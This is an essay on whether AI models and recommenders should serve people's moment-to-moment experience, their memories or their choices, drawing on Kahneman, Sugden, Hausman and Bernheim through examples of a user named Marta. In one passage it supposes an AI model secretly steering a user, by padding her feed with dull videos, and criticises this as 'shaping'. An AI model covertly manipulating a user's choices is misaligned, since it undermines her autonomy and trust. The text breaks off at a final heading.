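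In 1999 Kahneman called objective happiness a first approximation to happiness. A year later he wrote that it was only one constituent of the quality of life, though a significant one. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, likewise calls it highly controversial to say that well-being consists only of good experiences, and finds it more plausible that a measure of experience indicates one aspect of well-being. The experience machine is a serious objection to the idea that only experience matters, but not to the modest claim that, of two lives equally meaningful and equally in touch with reality, the more pleasant one is better.

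Alexandrova argues that who should make the value judgement, and when, is partly a moral question whose answer depends on the setting. During a colonoscopy, the main aim is to avoid unnecessary pain, so total utility is the right measure. In a criminal court, fairness matters more than how the participants feel. In deciding whether disabled people need more social workers, their feelings matter alongside their dignity and independence. She thinks the people concerned should normally have a say in which measure applies to them.

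An assistant is in a better position to follow that advice than a government, because it can ask. If Marta wants music to cheer her up while she cooks, she has already decided that her feelings during that hour should determine the choice, so the best music is whatever makes the hour most pleasant. The same is true if she asks which of two equally good dentists will hurt her less. But if she asks whether to confront her landlord, or whether to give up Portuguese, she hasn't said that her feelings along the way should decide the answer, and the assistant shouldn't assume they should.

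Even where experience is the right standard, it doesn't follow that the assistant may override the user's choices. Kahneman and colleagues say their findings are not meant to support paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. The findings do undermine one common argument against paternalism, that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. But Kahneman and colleagues think there are sounder arguments, such as the value of freedom and the risk that those with the power to coerce will abuse it.

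## What is the case for serving what people remember?

Kahneman later moved away from measuring happiness moment by moment because he came to think that most people want something else. The case for having an assistant aim for good memories can start with his reasons, although some of them support a different target.

### A ruined symphony and a forgotten holiday

*Living, and thinking about it* (Kahneman and Riis, 2005) describes a person as having two selves. The "experiencing self" lives through each moment and can answer the question "Does this hurt?" The "remembering self" judges past experiences and answers questions like "How was your vacation?" If a moment lasts about three seconds, a person has some 20,000 of them in a waking day and 500 million in a 70-year life. Almost all of them are forgotten. The two selves are a metaphor. Marta is one person, but what she reports during an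 experience can conflict with what she says about it later.

In his 2010 talk *The Riddle of Experience Vs. Memory*, Kahneman describes a man who listened to twenty minutes of glorious music on a recording that ended with a dreadful screech. The man said the noise had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman thinks it ruined only the memory, because the man had already enjoyed the music.

The story shows that a later event can't change how earlier moments felt. But to conclude that the experience was fine, we also have to assume its value lay in those separate moments. Someone who wanted to hear a symphony through to its last chord didn't get what he wanted, however much he enjoyed the first twenty minutes.

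The story also leaves out how the listener felt afterwards. Suppose 20 minutes of music gave him 8 points a minute, or 160 in total, and a ten-second screech at −9 a minute took away 1.5. If he then spent 80 minutes annoyed at −2 a minute, he lost another 160 points, and his total for the evening was −1.5. The screech didn't undo the pleasure he had already felt, but the annoyance that followed could have outweighed it.

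Kahneman also asks whether you would change your plans for your next holiday if you knew that, at the end of it, you would lose all your pictures and take a drug that wiped out your memory of the trip. If you would, he says, your two selves are in conflict, and you have to decide between them.

If someone would swap a trek in the Andes for a week by the pool because a drug was going to erase her memory of the holiday, she wanted the trek partly for what she would take home from it. But the drug would remove her verdict on the trip, the pleasure of thinking about it, the stories she could tell and whatever the trek had taught her. Her answer doesn't show which of these she cared about, and most of them would have affected her later experience.

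### Remembering as a pleasure in itself

Read distinguishes two ways people use memory. One is to judge a past experience, as when a listener is asked what a symphony was like and estimates how good it was. This estimate is remembered utility, and in Read's sense it has no feeling of its own. People also relive, reinterpret and talk about past events, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. Read calls this pleasure or displeasure "remembering utility". It needn't match the original feeling, since a disastrous camping trip can make a very enjoyable story.

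The pleasure of remembering already counts as experience, as when Marta enjoys her Lisbon photographs, and so does the pleasure of looking forward to something. If Marta will enjoy telling people about the trek for years, an assistant that serves her lived experience should recommend it for that reason, even if the trek itself is miserable. The assistant just has to include her experience in those later years.

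Kahneman doubted that the pleasure of remembering adds up to much. He called a three-week trip to Antarctica the best holiday of his life, yet he estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes thinking about it in the following four years. Looking through his 600 pictures would have taken another hour. At 16 waking hours a day, the trip gave him 336 waking hours, so even an hour and a half of remembering would be less than half a percent of the time he spent experiencing it.

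Kahneman's estimate leaves out brief, half-noticed recollections and any lasting change in how he felt about his life. He was also unusual by his own account. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he said that he almost never went back to photographs and had little empathy for people who relive their holidays. Someone who spends every winter planning and retelling her summer trip could get much of its pleasure that way.

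### How Kahneman changed his mind

In 2005 Kahneman, writing with Riis, withdrew his earlier claim that people's evaluations of their lives are merely flawed measures of how happy they are. They wrote that evaluation and memory matter in their own right, because they influence decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives. But they wanted researchers to measure experience and evaluation separately, without putting memory first, and thought the field had neglected experience.

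In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote, "I am my remembering self," and compared his experiencing self, which does his living, to a stranger (quoted in York University's *The Riddle Of Experience Vs Memory*, 2019). He found this odd, and the line reads more like a confession about how he saw himself than an argument that the experiencing self's pain doesn't matter.

In the 2018 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Kahneman why people don't spend more time with their friends, given how much they enjoy it. He replied that people don't try to maximise happiness in that sense. They want to be satisfied with themselves and with their lives, which leads them "in completely different directions". He gave this as one of his reasons for leaving happiness research. He didn't adopt life satisfaction as the answer, and in 2022 he said the problem had left him baffled.

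Kahneman's change of view rests on a claim about what people want, but not everyone wants the same thing. When the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred students in London to choose between high life satisfaction and being happy from day to day, about 60 percent chose life satisfaction and 40 percent chose day-to-day happiness. Dolan also pointed out to Kahneman that people's goals are a doubtful standard if people are bad at predicting what will be good for them. Kahneman's own experiments make this objection hard to answer, because the students who chose the longer cold-water trial also wanted what they chose.

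The wish to be satisfied with one's life is harder to dismiss as a mistake than the preference for the longer cold-water trial, because people keep that wish after thinking about it. Few people would still want the longer trial after comparing the two second by second, but many want children or a doctorate even though they know it will bring them many bad evenings.

### Why a good memory might be worth serving

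Kahneman's most frequent argument is that memories are all we get to keep, because a happy moment is gone in an instant and the memory stays. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the moment mattered less, as the example of the amnesiac's shocks shows. A memory that lasts forty years does its owner no obvious good if she never recalls or uses it, and if she does recall it, the pleasure counts as experience.

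Memories also guide what people do next, and Kahneman and colleagues think that remembered utility evolved for this purpose. In a talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, Kahneman said that remembered utility is the only thing we can learn to maximise from personal experience. Someone who has forgotten how an evening felt can learn only from what she remembers of it.

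This argument is weaker if an assistant has a record of Marta's feelings, because she could learn from that as well as from her memory. The value of a pleasant memory also depends on what it leads her to do again. A joke at the end of a Portuguese lesson helps her learn the language if it brings her back next Tuesday, but a small win at the end of an hour of online gambling could bring her back to lose a month's rent.

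Another argument is that adding up moments leaves out some of an experience's meaning. Total utility ignores the order in which feelings come, but people tell their lives as stories, and Kahneman says that changes, significant moments and endings define a story. He adds that reaching or missing a goal affects how people remember the whole effort. Two climbers may have had equally cold and tiring days, but if only one reached the summit, she will probably think her expedition went better, and many people would agree with her.

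Kahneman and Riis disagree with part of this. If a 60-year-old woman was much happier in one decade of her life than in another, they see no compelling reason why it should matter whether the good decade was her thirties or her forties. They think the order of events matters only when it changes how the events feel, as it would if someone won $1,000 just after winning $1,000,000.

Their example is persuasive partly because it leaves out what the woman was doing. If she spent the bad decade training as a surgeon and the good one practising, the second decade gives the effort of the first a purpose. But that is a reason to take her aims into account when judging the two decades, which the peak-end rule doesn't do. The last half minute of the cold-water trial hurt less than the first minute, but it didn't make the first minute meaningful.

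Marta has the last word on what she values in a week, but she can be wrong about how much of it she spent bored, which is a question of fact. If she says she had a lovely week, it seems presumptuous for an assistant to tell her that her ratings average only +1.8. But those ratings are also her own opinion, and she gave them when she was best placed to know how she felt.

### Worse throughout, and too short to notice

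The cold-water trial remains the clearest objection to serving memory. Anyone who serves remembered utility has to say that the longer trial was better to give people, even though the extra time only added pain. It is hard to justify that without appealing to something else, such as whether they would come back.

Neglecting duration causes more trouble over longer periods. Kahneman and Riis give the example of health economists judging ten years on dialysis to be worth as much as eight years in perfect health. That judgement is impossible under a standard that gives no weight to years. A treatment that kept someone free of pain for five years would score about the same as one that did so for one year, provided the best and last days were alike.

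Ordinary users would probably object to a system that ignored how long an experience lasted, since people agree that duration matters when someone points it out. So a defender of memory can't simply appeal to respect for people's own judgement, because people judge their memories to be mistaken about duration.

### Should a doctor add a mild minute?

*Preferring more pain to less* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, quotes an ethical question that Kahneman posed in 1994. A doctor has finished a colonoscopy and the patient is in intense pain. Stopping at once would bring relief but leave him with a terrible memory. Should she ask his consent to prolong the pain in a milder form, so that he remembers the procedure more favourably?

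According to the post, a patient in pain would presumably refuse the extra minute, but might later envy a friend whose doctor had added it without asking. Asking him at that moment therefore doesn't settle the matter, because his answer might conflict with his later opinion, and this conflict between experience and memory is the one we are trying to resolve.

In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) thinks it would be wrong to add the pain, and reports that Kahneman couldn't bring himself to recommend it either. Broome thinks it would be wrong because pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and wherever it comes in an episode, so there should be as little of it as possible. He thinks enjoyment is different because its value depends on its being nice for the person who has it. If someone would rather a concert ended straight after its best piece, he thinks we should let her have the shorter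 concert.

Broome finds the same asymmetry in views about having children. Many people think a couple has a duty not to have a child whose life would be full of pain, but no duty to have one whose life would be fun. He admits the asymmetry probably can't be worked out coherently, so he offers it more as an explanation of the intuition than as a defence.

Even if he is right about pain, his principle doesn't always require the doctor to stop. If there should be as little pain as possible, later pain counts too, and an extra minute that brings a patient back for screening might prevent a painful cancer. Redelmeier and colleagues tested the gentler ending partly because they hoped it would improve return rates. If the five-point difference they found was real, doctors would have to extend the procedure for about twenty patients to bring one more back. That seems worth a minute of mild discomfort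 for each of them. But the patients' future health is what justifies the extra minute, and someone who cared only about total utility could accept it.

The harder case is a patient who will never need another colonoscopy. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She argues that Kahneman's results can be interpreted in several ways, each bringing in different values that bear on what the doctor should do.

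It matters why people prefer the longer episode. If they prefer it because they misjudge how much it hurt, a doctor who goes along with them is acting on an error. But they may want a less distressing memory, which is reasonable and may be worth a little pain. The preference in the cold-water study looks more like an error, since people almost always chose the short trial when they saw written profiles of both. After a frightening operation, the wish for a gentler memory could matter much more.

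Other philosophers see less of a problem. Perrett (1999), in an article also called *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000), a reply to Beardman, agrees with her that the preferences needn't be irrational and concludes that they place no pressing moral demand on medical practitioners.

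The doctor could ask before the procedure, when the patient is calm and can consider both the pain and the memory. Someone who dreads coming back every few years might accept the extra minute, while someone having a single examination might refuse it. The gentler ending may work less well on patients who know its purpose, but taking that risk is better than secretly prolonging someone's pain because he will be grateful afterward.

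### Is a life evaluation just a bigger memory?

Kahneman's later interviews are about satisfaction with life, while his experiments were about memories of single episodes. Life satisfaction may not be just a larger version of such a memory, although both are judgments people make afterwards and both can differ from how the time felt.

But Marta's verdict on a week concerns only how it felt, while in saying how satisfied she is with her life, she may think about her job, her marriage, her savings and whether she has done what she set out to do. She could remember nearly every week fondly and still think she had wasted her thirties. Kahneman and Riis say that life satisfaction is even further from experience than answers to a question about how happy someone has been lately.

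So his change of view gives only limited support to serving remembered utility. If people want a life they can be satisfied with, an assistant has much more reason to help Marta learn Portuguese than to make Tuesday's lesson end pleasantly.

Life evaluations also have problems. In surveys, the French report life satisfaction about half a standard deviation lower than Americans do, which is as large as the gap between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis find it hard to believe that the average French worker feels as bad as the average unemployed American. They suspect that the French are grumpier when they describe their lives.

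Health surveys give Kahneman and Riis some reason for this suspicion. The French also rate their health much lower than Americans rate theirs, yet they live three years longer. Across 18 rich Western countries, average self-rated health correlated at 0.85 with average life satisfaction and at −0.03 with adult life expectancy. Ratings of health and life satisfaction may therefore partly reflect a national habit of speaking well or badly of one's circumstances. However, life expectancy is only one aspect of health, and Kahneman and Riis had no measurements of daily feeling in France to confirm their suspicion.

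A user's tendency to rate her life too low matters less to an assistant that serves only her, because it affects all her answers. If Marta always rates her life a point too low, the assistant can still tell whether she is more satisfied this year than last. But it would be wrong to compare her score with those of more cheerful users and conclude that she needs help.

### Money, satisfaction and daily feeling

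Income is now the standard test of whether life satisfaction and daily feeling differ. Kahneman and Riis report a day reconstruction study of 1,018 working women in Texas, whose income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with how much they enjoyed the day. Their enjoyment depended far more on their immediate circumstances, averaging 4.68 out of 6 when they were socialising with friends and 2.15 when they were dealing only with their boss.

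In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton found a similar split in a much larger American survey. According to *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, they found that life evaluation was closely related to income, while emotional well-being stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. Kahneman said in his talk that he had rarely seen a line as flat as the one for emotional well-being above that income.

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) challenged this with more than a million reports that people gave during their daily lives. Their feelings improved linearly with the logarithm of income, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 made as much difference as going from $80,000 to $160,000. Killingsworth objected that the 2010 study had relied on yes-or-no questions that people answered afterwards. Such questions can't distinguish someone who is fairly happy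 from someone who is very happy, so they may produce a plateau that doesn't exist.

Kahneman then reanalysed the 2021 data with his critic Killingsworth and with Mellers, but without Deaton. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), the three accepted that the earlier measure had suffered from this ceiling, and they found the flattening only among the least happy 20 percent of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in that group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped rising. It rose steadily for people in the middle, and faster above $100,000 for the happiest.

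Even the remaining flat stretch is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues set their threshold at $100,000, the 2010 study's figure adjusted for inflation, and fitted a separate line on each side of it. The lines didn't have to meet, so in their model the happiness of the unhappiest 15 percent jumps at $100,000. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line. If there was any flattening, it came above $200,000, where there were few people to measure.

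Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether richer people feel better day to day at all. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites several studies of time-use surveys that found no relation between income and daily happiness. But the popular conclusion from 2010, that beyond a comfortable salary more money increases satisfaction but not happiness, is no longer well supported. Income now seems to be related to both, though to different degrees.

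Whether an assistant serves experience or satisfaction could still affect its advice about a particular job. Suppose Marta can earn $140,000 instead of $80,000 if she works unusual hours and sleeps less. The raise is about four fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so Killingsworth's figures associate it with somewhat better days as well as higher satisfaction. But the women in Texas who slept very well rated their enjoyment of the day at 4.05 on average, against 2.80 for those who slept very badly, while income made almost no difference. Unhappiness can also cause bad sleep, so lack of sleep may explain only part of that gap. If it explains even half, Marta could take the job, be more satisfied with her life and enjoy most of her days less.

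## What is the case for serving what people choose?

An assistant could judge Marta's decision to take the $140,000 job by how her days feel, by how she remembers them or by how satisfied she is with her life. It could also accept her decision and help her get the job. Economists have mostly taken that approach for well over half a century, treating whatever people choose as what is good for them. Three different arguments support it.

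### Knowledge, autonomy and other aims

The evidential argument is that Marta knows things about her life that nobody else does, such as how tired she gets and how much she dislikes her present boss. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, adds that we know how we feel, while other people can only guess.

This argument depends on how good Marta's information is. If an assistant had a year's record of her moods and could predict her reaction to night shifts better than she could, it would have no evidential reason to follow her choice. Her errors in memory and forecasting also weaken the argument.

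The argument from autonomy is that Marta's life is hers, so a helper has no standing to replace her aims with its own, even if she is a poor judge. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) define autonomy as the control a person has over her own evaluations and choices. They contrast rational persuasion, which leaves her in control, with "shaping", which exploits flaws in her decision-making to steer her towards one option. An assistant that told Marta about research on shift work would be persuading her. If it listed the lower-paid job first because people tend to pick the first option, it would be shaping her choice, even if that job was better for her.

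Marta's autonomy limits how an assistant may influence her, but it often doesn't determine what the assistant should aim for. If she asks it to pick a film, she has handed over the choice, and the assistant still needs some idea of what makes a film a good pick.

One argument for serving what people choose is that they choose for reasons other than feeling. Bernheim imagines a woman at a party who says she would be happier drinking wine but chooses soda because she has to drive home. A measure of her happiness that evening would favour the wine. Loewenstein and Ubel criticise researchers for measuring only momentary feelings, which leaves out meaning and purpose. A choice can reflect everything a person cares about without anyone having to list it. But it may also fail to reflect what they care about, as when someone takes a cockroach-shaped chocolate just because it is bigger.

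Suppose Marta turns down a job because she wrongly believes the office is two hours away. Her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her, and it may not serve her other aims either. The argument from autonomy still applies, so the assistant should tell her how far away the office is and leave the decision to her.

### Kahneman and Sugden on public policy

In 2005, Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden examined whether governments should judge policies by people's preferences or by their experience. Governments sometimes have to value things that nobody buys directly, such as a quieter street. One common method is to ask people how much they would pay for such things.

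Kahneman and Sugden distrust surveys that ask people what they would pay for something, because the answers depend on forecasts of how they will feel. If a government asks residents what they would pay to stop a new flight path, for instance, they may name too high a sum, because the question focuses their attention on the noise and they don't foresee getting used to it.

The alternative is to measure how people feel. Researchers could use day reconstruction to compare people who live under a flight path with similar people who don't, without asking anyone to forecast their feelings. Kahneman and Sugden say only that this "might circumvent" the problems with stated preferences. They also cite a 1982 paper by Neil Weinstein with evidence against adaptation to neighbourhood noise. If people get used to some things and not others, that is a reason to measure each case.

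But the focusing illusion also distorts judgements of life satisfaction, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Switching from preferences to happiness therefore doesn't guarantee stable answers, though day reconstruction should be less prone to the illusion.

Adaptation is also a problem for anyone who relies on experience alone. The dialysis patients in Riis's study felt about as good as healthy people, so a government that counted only mood would see little benefit in sparing people dialysis, apart from any years of life saved. Yet even people who correctly expect to adapt can have reasons to avoid it, such as wanting to travel or keep a demanding job. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) criticises the proposal to redirect welfare economics from preferences towards happiness, although he doesn't think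 that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why getting what you prefer can't be the same as being well off. People don't always prefer what is in their own interest, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman developed the view in a 2012 book, where he defines a preference as a person's ranking of options after considering everything she thinks relevant. In this view, preferences are evidence of welfare but don't constitute it.

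Hausman thinks this evidence is good only when preferences are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Marta's choice of a dentist is usually self-interested. But it is badly informed if she has confused him with another dentist of the same name, and distorted if she stays with a bad dentist out of inertia. Hausman also counts inattention, short-sightedness, addiction and akrasia (acting against one's own judgement) as distortions.

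Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that even self-interested preferences have not yet been shown to be reliable evidence of welfare. We can check a thermometer because we have other ways of telling how hot something is. Checking preferences in the same way seems to require an independent account of welfare, and Hausman hopes to manage without one, as the title of Hausman (2022), *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, suggests. This problem is partly answered by the fact that most theories of welfare agree about many cases, so we can check whether people's choices tend to protect them from pain, loneliness and early death without deciding what welfare is.

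Requiring preferences to be self-interested makes more sense for measuring welfare than for building an assistant. If Marta gives up a weekend to help her sister move house, Hausman would say her choice reveals little about her own welfare. But an assistant that refused to book a van because the move wouldn't benefit her would be a bad one. The argument from plural aims supports helping Marta with the move even if she gains nothing from it.

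### Can anyone subtract the mistakes?

Many behavioural economists want to keep preferences as the standard but remove the errors. They try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and to satisfy that preference. Hausman calls this "preference purification". In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

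Sometimes this is easy. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less.

It is much harder when there is no such fact to check against. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students received the mug first, and the median price at which they would sell it was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the way the experimenters described the choice shouldn't have mattered so much. But we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

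A puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais raises the same problem for choices under risk. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability and adds up the results. Let S be the utility of $500,000, L the utility of $2.5 million, and zero the utility of winning nothing. The first preference implies

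S > 0.10L + 0.89S, so 0.11S > 0.10L

The second preference implies 0.10L > 0.11S, which contradicts what the first implies. The theory therefore rules out holding both, but it doesn't determine which one to give up.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had made both choices himself, then asked himself whether he would exchange a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this kind of reflection, but they see no reason to think it leads to the one correct answer.

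In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (a co-author of *Back to Bentham?*) proposed correcting such preferences by formula. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor would estimate how far those answers departed from the true probabilities, then calculate what the patient would have preferred had he used the probabilities correctly. Infante and colleagues object that people who answer such questions have no false belief to correct, even though they behave as if they did, because the questioner has just told them the probabilities.

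Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor who has to make a decision may use the formula to clean up messy data. They object only to her claiming that the result is what the patient really wanted. An assistant that has to act on Marta's inconsistent choices could likewise use its estimates without claiming that they show what she really wants.

### No perfect chooser inside

To show that removing errors need not leave a single preference, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be.

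He may still find that his reasons don't settle which is better overall. If so, he doesn't break any rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front of him, as Joe does. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but that preference would be arbitrary, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on a mistaken picture of people as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists sometimes distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but nobody has shown that slow thinking by itself produces the complete and consistent preferences this inner agent would have. In a later exchange, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse purification (*'On the Econ within'*, 2016).

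Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends the idea behind purification without this inner agent. He appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. If Marta prefers Lisbon to Porto, Porto to Madrid and Madrid to Lisbon, a friend can fault her preferences as inconsistent without supposing that a perfectly rational Marta is hidden inside her. But she could restore consistency by reversing any one of the three, so the friend still can't work out which city she should visit.

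### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden concludes that economists should stop looking for true preferences. In slides for a talk, Sugden (2023) asks how satisfying preferences can be the standard if they change with things that don't matter to the person. He describes purification, the attempt to recover hidden true preferences, as an emerging consensus among behavioural economists and reports that Kahneman approved of it. In *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics*, he argues that no empirical method can recover such preferences if people don't have them.

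Sugden's alternative, which he places in the classical liberal tradition, is to value people's opportunities. Being able to choose either cake or fruit is better for Joe than being able to choose only one of them, even if his choice depends on which is at the front. Sugden also questions the assumption that economists should advise a benevolent planner. He would rather address citizens and treat officials as their agents. People who know that their choices vary with the setting may still want their agents to respect those choices.

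That relationship fits an assistant well, since it is supposed to act for its user. Sugden's standard gives the assistant a reason not to hide options from Marta, but little help in ranking them. If she can already watch any of 10,000 films, the order in which the assistant lists them doesn't change her opportunities, but the film it puts first strongly influences what she watches.

### Discarding only misunderstandings

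Bernheim also doubts that people already have a complete set of true preferences. He thinks they often weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. But he still wants to use choices to measure welfare, so he needs a way to decide which choices to trust.

Bernheim separates direct judgements, about what people want for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get it. Suppose a red box contains apples and a yellow one contains pears. Norma likes apples better than pears and bananas better than apples. She picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Her choice of box is a mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her taste in fruit. Bernheim would discard her choice of box and defer to the choice she would make with both boxes open.

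The same test can apply to feelings. If Norma wants fruit for the pleasure it gives her, she may be wrong about how much pleasure a pear will bring, just as she was wrong about the box. Many of the forecasting errors that Kahneman and Sugden describe would then count as misunderstandings, and the choice of the longer cold-water trial arguably would too.

After discarding such choices, Bernheim counts one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule can leave some comparisons undecided. If Norma's informed choices imply that an object is worth anywhere from $3 to $5 to her, depending on how the offer is presented, he concludes that its value to her lies between $3 and $5 and doesn't try to narrow the range.

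A critic could say that almost every choice is indirect, because people choose jobs, films and flats for what they expect to get from them, so few choices may be safe from misunderstanding. Bernheim replies that behavioural economists have found errors in limited areas, which doesn't show that all human reasoning is defective. He also wants evidence before anyone attributes a hidden preference to someone. If Norman never orders salad in any setting, an economist who insists that he really prefers it and avoids it out of habit has probably invented the preference.

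Sunstein proposes a similar practical rule in *Behavioral welfare economics*. He would presume that a choice is good for the chooser if it mainly affects her, is informed, and is sufficiently free from bias, but evidence could overturn this presumption. He hopes people who disagree about what welfare is could still accept this rule.

### The late-night feed

Suppose Marta opens a video feed in bed at half past eleven most nights and is still watching at one. Each morning she tells her assistant that she wishes she hadn't. A system that served only her choices would keep showing her videos. But before overriding those choices, an assistant needs a reason to trust what she says in the morning more than what she chooses at night.

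Hausman's conditions cast doubt on the choices she makes at night, which are self-interested but could well be short-sighted or akratic. They are akratic only if she already thinks, while watching, that she ought to stop. If at midnight she thinks another hour is worth a tired morning, she isn't acting against her own judgement at the time.

Her morning judgement may be distorted as well. By then the pleasure is over and she feels tired, so she may give the tiredness too much weight, as hungry office workers did with their hunger when choosing next week's snack. She can also wish she had slept more without giving anything up, whereas going to bed at half past eleven would mean missing the videos.

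Complete self-control would help Marta carry out a decision, but she would still have to decide how much sleep an hour of videos is worth. Sugden complains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "better off, as judged by themselves". The phrase is clearly ambiguous in Marta's case, because she judges differently at midnight and at breakfast.

Sugden's emphasis on opportunity supports keeping the feed available, but its implications are less clear if Marta asks the assistant to lock the feed at midnight. Being able to set a lock gives her an extra option in the evening, but the lock takes one away at night, and someone who cares about her opportunities has to decide which matters more.

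An assistant that followed Bernheim would first check whether Marta misunderstands what she is choosing. Suppose she opens the feed each night expecting to watch for ten minutes, but her history shows that she usually watches for ninety. The assistant could show her the record. If she believes it and carries on as before, her mistake about the time no longer explains her behaviour.

It could then offer her a different choice. Bernheim argues that someone who sincerely says, "I wish I could get myself to stop drinking so much!" would choose to limit her drinking if she could commit in advance. Likewise, the assistant could ask Marta at eight in the evening whether she wants the feed to close at midnight. If she says no every time, her morning remarks probably express tiredness more than a wish to live differently. If she says yes, her choice supports what she says in the morning.

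Marta might set the limit at eight and ask to lift it at midnight, fully understanding both decisions. Bernheim wouldn't automatically side with the earlier one. Many cultures value living in the moment, and he wonders whether economists who always favour long-term plans are just successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them. He does think evidence about the brain justifies distrusting some choices in drug addiction. But he calls that a narrow basis, and watching videos until one in the morning isn't enough to show that Marta is addicted.

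The argument from autonomy matters most for how the assistant acts on what it learns. If the assistant closes the feed at midnight because Marta asked it to, it carries out her decision, but if it secretly fills the feed with dull videos so that she gives up, it is shaping her choice, even if she gets to sleep at the same hour either way.

She may also have a reason for watching that neither her mood nor her complaints reveal. That hour and a half may be the only part of the day when nobody wants anything from her. If so, a lock would give her more sleep but take away her time alone, and she might prefer help finding an hour to herself earlier in the evening.

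## Which of the three do recommenders track?

Recommenders learn mainly from users' behaviour. The app behind Marta's late-night feed records that she opened it at half past eleven and watched for ninety minutes, but not whether she enjoyed watching or what she said about it at breakfast. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

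Some platforms also collect ratings and survey answers. The table sets out what each signal is mainly evidence of and what it misses.

| Signal | Mainly evidence of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Predicted utility and decision utility | How the video felt once it started |
| Viewing time | Decision utility | Whether the user liked it, and what else she could have done with the time |
| Return visit | Decision utility, often guided by memory | How much she gained from coming back, and whether she came out of habit |
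| Star rating | Remembered utility | How long the experience lasted, and the views of people who don't rate |
| Survey straight after a video | Remembered utility while the memory is fresh, if the question is about enjoyment | The effect of the video on the rest of the evening |
| Later question about regret | Hindsight judgement | How pleasant the time was while it lasted |

A survey after a thirty-second clip comes closest to measuring instant utility, because Marta has had little time to forget how she felt. But platforms often ask about something else.

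### Asking people what they expect

Marta may click on a film because she expects to love it or because it was at the top of the screen. To measure predicted utility separately, someone has to ask her before she watches. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues did this in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), using MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations. From March 2023 to May 2024, the homepage showed each user a row of eight films. For any they hadn't seen, users could say how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were.

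These answers help show what a recommendation is worth. If Marta would have watched a film anyway, recommending it does nothing for her, even if she later gives it five stars. A recommendation benefits her only if it changes what she watches, usually by changing what she expects, and ratings alone can't show whether it did.

The dataset also contains the same users' ratings, so researchers can compare a person's forecast for a film with her later rating. But people mostly watch films they expect to like, so researchers can check few forecasts of boredom. Someone who picks the films she expects to like most will also tend to pick ones she has overestimated. She could be disappointed on average even if her forecasts across all films were right on average.

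The site asked users about three million times and got 28,457 answers from 3,199 people, a response rate of just under 1 percent. Another 19,182 users never answered. Platforms rely on clicks partly because users produce billions of them with no extra effort.

### How longer sessions can mean lower welfare

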